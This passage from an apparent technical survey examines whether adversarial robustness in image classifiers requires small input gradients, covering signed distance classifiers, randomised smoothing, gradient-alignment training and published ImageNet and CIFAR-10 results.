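Gradients can't be small everywhere, because the scores have to change between one class and another. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance D apart, and each image's correct class outscores the other by M. The gap between the two scores then changes by 2M along the line joining the images, so its slope must be at least 2M/D somewhere on that line. The closest pair of differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, so with M = 1 the slope must reach at least 9.4. If the scores are flat within 8/255 of both images, the slope must reach at least 13.4, because the whole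 change has to happen over the shorter distance in between.

### Signed distance classifiers

The signed distance function, introduced earlier as the distance to the boundary with a sign that gives the class, is a natural candidate for a robust classifier with large gradients. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a proof that it is 1-Lipschitz:

1. If x and y are in the same class, moving from one to the other changes the distance to any point of the other class by at most ‖x − y‖.
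2. If they are in different classes, the straight line between them crosses the boundary. The distances from x and y to the crossing point add up to ‖x − y‖, so the function changes by no more than that.

The lemma covers any connected set of inputs, but step 2 needs the line to stay inside the set. In a U-shaped set with the boundary at the bottom of the U, the function can change by twice the distance between the two tips. This doesn't matter for images, because every point on the line between two valid images is also a valid image.

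Brau and colleagues point out that the gradient of the distance function has norm 1 almost everywhere. Conversely, if a smooth score has gradient norm 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary.

In a 1-Lipschitz network, a gradient norm below 1 weakens the robustness certificate. Suppose the decision boundary is at x = 0, and one network has the score x while another has the score min(x, 1). At x = 3, the first network has a gradient of 1 and a certified radius of 3, which is the true distance to the boundary. The second has a gradient of 0 and a certified radius of only 1. Both networks make the same predictions, so the larger gradient improves the certificate without changing the actual robustness. Designers use orthogonal matrices and sorting activations to keep the gradient from shrinking.

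Signed distance classifiers show that robustness can increase while the raw gradient norm stays the same. The norm is 1 whether an image is 0.1 or 2 from the boundary. But the norm divided by the margin shrinks as robustness grows. The margin here equals the distance, so this ratio is 10 for the nearer image and 0.5 for the farther one.

Networks can be trained to approximate these functions. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) trained 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the distance from an input to the region that contains normal data, and used this distance to detect anomalies. Because a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can change the score by at most ε, they can certify the detector's performance without extra computation. They report that the method is competitive with other detectors on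 tabular and image data, and much more robust to attack.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes a robust classifier from a network that may have very large input gradients. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the original network, and predicts the class with the most votes. Brau and colleagues note that the method works with any network because it uses only the network's predictions.

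Averaging over noise removes rapid changes. If we average the sine margin over noise with σ = 0.05, the wave shrinks by a factor of about 270,000, and the steepest slope falls from 50 to about 0.0002. The original network is still just as steep. Smoothing averages votes instead of scores, but the effect is similar.

The certified radius comes from a comparison with a linear classifier. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets class A, and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

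1. If the original network has a flat boundary at distance d from x, then p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p).
2. Among all networks with the same p at x, the one whose vote falls fastest when x moves in a given direction has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.
3. So for any network, moving x by a distance r lowers σΦ⁻¹(p) by at most r. This quantity is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm.
4. Class A keeps its majority as long as p stays above one half, which is guaranteed for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

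If q is the probability of the runner-up class, the radius is

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019, and Salman and colleagues derived it from the Lipschitz property the same year. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, a 90% vote certifies a radius of 0.64 and a 99% vote certifies 1.16.

Brau and colleagues note that each prediction takes a lot of computation. They also note that the guarantee holds only with high probability, because we have to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if every copy gets the same class, the certified radius for σ = 0.5 at 99.9% confidence is only 0.75 with 100 copies, but rises to 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000.

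Randomised smoothing makes the vote robust, not the original network, which can keep its large gradients. The gradient norm of σΦ⁻¹(p) never exceeds 1, so this is another way to get robustness from smoothness.

### Gradients of published ImageNet models

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained models that other researchers had published. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. AutoAttack used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

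| Model | Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.35 | 0.00 | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99 | 34.96 | 56.82 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 84.84 | 0.00 | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86 | 56.16 | 37.42 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 86.13 | 0.00 | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53 | 59.56 | 33.73 |

The robust models' gradients are 53 to 104 times smaller, and differences in confidence are unlikely to explain the gap. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of score gradients, and its ℓ1 norm is at most twice that of the largest score gradient. For ordinary Swin-B, the largest score gradient must therefore have an average ℓ1 norm of at least 1,946.

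Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also split the images by whether a ten-step attack succeeded. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average gradient norm was 10.96 where the attack failed and 75.90 where it succeeded. This gap is weaker evidence that small gradients protect individual images than it looks, because more than half of the second group consists of images that the network misclassified even without an attack (about 23% of all images, compared with 41% for the whole group). The loss gradients on those images are large partly because the loss itself is large. In a separate comparison, the adversarially trained network's gradient norms were also concentrated at high values on misclassified images.

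The comparison between models is more convincing than the one between images, but it still shows only a correlation. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once. All three robust models are also about 8 to 12 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images than their ordinary counterparts.

### Aligning gradients with image edges

The input gradient of a robust network also resembles the image, while that of an ordinary network looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by comparing each pixel's influence on the score with how sharply the image changes there. The correlation, computed on logarithms, was −0.45 for an ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 for both the gradient-penalised and the adversarially trained networks.

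To find out whether this resemblance causes robustness, they trained a Swin-B to have it. For each training image they compute an edge map by squaring the horizontal and vertical rates of change and adding them. They then pick a class at random, favouring those the network considers likely, and add the penalty

1 − cos(gradient of that class's score, edge map)

The cosine depends only on direction, so changing the gradient's length doesn't change the penalty. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.16% for an adversarially trained network. On unperturbed images, their accuracies were close, at 76.80% and 77.20%.

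Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the effect as independent of the gradient norm. Their penalty is independent of it, but they don't report the trained network's gradient norm, so we can't tell whether it fell anyway.

The margin gradient might have shrunk, because the edge map is the same for every class, so the penalty pushes the score gradients of all the likely classes in the same direction. The prediction depends on differences between scores, and gradients that point the same way partly cancel when we subtract them. Suppose two score gradients have lengths 10 and 9. Their difference, the margin gradient, has length 13.5 if they are perpendicular but only 1 if they point in the same direction, even though neither score gradient has become shorter. The loss gradient shrinks in the same way, because its weights on the score gradients add up to zero.

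Two variants of the experiment failed. Training the network to align its loss gradient with the edges made no progress in 27 epochs. Aligning the absolute values of the score gradient produced gradients at the edges, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network wasn't robust. A gradient can therefore highlight the right parts of an image without making the network robust.

### Aligning gradients with a target class

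Ganz, Kawar and Elad had already tried a similar penalty with a different target for each class in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022). Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned if changing an image along them makes it look more like the target class to a person. Adversarially trained networks have this property, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton also found it under randomised smoothing in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019).

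Ganz and colleagues trained on unperturbed images and penalised the angle between each class's score gradient and a target direction. They tried four targets:

- the direction from the image to one fixed image of the class
- the direction to the average image of the class
- the direction to the nearest of a limited set of images from the class
- a direction from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images

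The diffusion model estimates the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable, either overall or as a member of a given class. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the overall direction from the class direction gives the direction that makes the image more likely to belong to that class.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), with accuracies in per cent. The ℓ2 radius is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ radius is 8/255.

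| Training method | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, ℓ2 | ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | ViT, no attack | ViT, ℓ2 | ViT, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| One image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
| Class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| Nearest image | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 | 79.00 | 13.91 | 0.15 |
| Diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.10 |
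| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |

Even a single fixed image per class gave the ResNet-18 substantial ℓ2 robustness. A stronger penalty improved both alignment and robustness. The diffusion target did especially well on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. The ℓ2 robust accuracy there was 65.96%, compared with 46.33% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. The diffusion target also raised the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of a TRADES network on CIFAR-10 from 43.54% to 45.78%. The diffusion model may supply extra information about the images as well as align the gradients, which could explain why the ViT also became more accurate on unattacked images.

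Ganz and colleagues say they penalise the direction of the gradients regardless of their norm. Their main results don't include gradient norms, so they don't show whether the gradients stayed large, and neither does the edge experiment. Their toy dataset suggests how the norm could fall. Its points lie on a line in the plane, in six groups that alternate between two classes, with neighbouring groups about 45 apart. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius 15, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy and an aligned one had 75.5%.

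On this dataset, the classifier needs its score to change along the line but not across it. Write a for the part of the gradient along the line and θ for the angle between the gradient and the line. The gradient norm is then

a / cos θ

The data largely determine a, because the score has to change by a certain amount between groups. If alignment raises the cosine from 0.1 to 0.9 while a stays the same, the norm falls by a factor of nine. A penalty on direction alone can therefore shrink the gradient relative to the margin by removing the part that isn't needed to classify the data. The unused frequencies in Ma and colleagues' work, described earlier, are another example of such a part.

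*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) also explains alignment through robustness to changes that lead away from natural images. It distinguishes weak, "bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy and alignment differently. On this account, more robustness doesn't always improve alignment.

### Copying the gradients of a robust network

A robust network can also supply the target gradients. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) trained a student network on unperturbed images so that its loss gradients matched those of an adversarially trained teacher. A discriminator network was trained to distinguish the student's gradients from the teacher's, while the student was trained to make the discriminator misclassify them. The student's loss also penalised the squared difference between the two networks' gradients on each image.

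The teacher can be trained on a different dataset from the student. The table compares three CIFAR-10 students with an adversarially trained network, under gradient attacks with increasing numbers of steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Two of the students had a teacher trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which takes larger images, so the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged either by interpolation or by a learned layer.

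| Network | No attack | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, MNIST teacher | 93.6 | 63.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | – |
| Student, interpolated images | 88.7 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Student, learned enlargement | 93.2 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The student with interpolated images did almost as well as the adversarially trained network, even after 100 attack steps. The figures for the MNIST teacher are less trustworthy because accuracy was still falling quickly at 20 steps. The student with the learned enlargement layer had shown a similar decline and ended at 18.7%. Chan and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

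This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gradients' direction from that of their length. The squared difference is smallest when the student's gradients have the same length as the teacher's, which are probably small because the teacher is robust. The discriminator can also detect a difference in length, and Chan and colleagues prove that its loss term is lowest when the two sets of gradients are equal. In a CIFAR-100 test, removing the squared difference lowered accuracy under a 20-step attack from 21.7% to 16.0%, and removing the discriminator lowered it to 3.9%. The paper doesn't report gradient norms for either network.

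Results from a related method call for caution. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019), from the same group, trained networks to have gradients that resemble images and reported better robustness. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence that appears to be this one, and found that its robust accuracy was 0.26% under AutoAttack, down from the reported 15.5%.

### A fair test

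To find out whether robustness and gradient size can come apart in trained networks, we have to measure the gradient relative to the margin, because rescaling the scores changes the raw norm without changing any prediction. For an image with predicted class y, the useful quantity is

min over other classes j of [F_y(x) − F_j(x)] / ‖∇F_y(x) − ∇F_j(x)‖\*

This ratio is the distance to the boundary if the scores are linear. *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization* (2021) uses the exact version for single neurons, with the dual norm that matches the attack. *FaiR-N* (2020) starts from the same ratio as an approximation for whole networks, but applies it to the softmax probabilities, where saturation can distort it. For the earlier logistic classifier with w = 10 and x = 2, the ratio computed from scores is 2, the true distance, but the ratio computed from probabilities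 is about 24 million.

A fair test would compare two networks with the same architecture and nearly equal accuracy on unperturbed images, since a network can gain robustness by giving up accuracy. It would use images that both networks classify correctly and report the ratio for each image, because a few images with very large gradients can dominate an average. It would also measure robustness with AutoAttack or an equally strong attack.

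The inequality at the start of this section tells us what to look for. If an image with margin M resists every perturbation up to ε, the margin can't fall by more than M, so

g/M ≤ 1/ε + νε/(2M)

where g and ν now describe the margin instead of the loss. Without curvature, the gradient divided by the margin can't exceed 1/ε, which is about 64 for an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. A network that resisted strong attacks on many images with ratios above that limit would be robust despite its large gradients. The sine example meets this condition for any radius above 0.02.

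The table assesses the experiments. "Partly" means the researchers used long or varied gradient attacks but, as far as their main results show, not a full suite of attacks like AutoAttack.

| Comparison | Similar accuracy without attack | Strong attack | Gradient size reported | Divided by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, published models | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, gradient penalty and adversarial training | yes | yes | yes | no |
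| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, edge alignment and adversarial training | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ganz and colleagues, aligned and ordinary ResNet-18 | no | yes | no | no |
| Chan and colleagues, student with interpolated images and adversarial training | yes | partly | no | no |
| Srinivas and colleagues, low-curvature and ordinary training | yes | partly | yes | no |

None of these comparisons meets every condition. The closest is between the gradient-penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks. Their average gradient norms are equal, but the adversarially trained network is more robust, so gradient size at the images alone doesn't determine robustness. Both networks have small gradients, though, so the comparison can't show whether a robust network could have large ones.

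Srinivas and colleagues' low-curvature network is the closest measured evidence that a network can become more robust without smaller input gradients, but its gain was slight. All the large gains in that study came with smaller gradients.

Yang and colleagues' results on Restricted ImageNet also support this, since their TRADES network was both steeper and more robust than the gradient-regularised one. But if the TRADES network's margins were more than 2.4 times as large as the other network's, it would be smoother relative to its margins.
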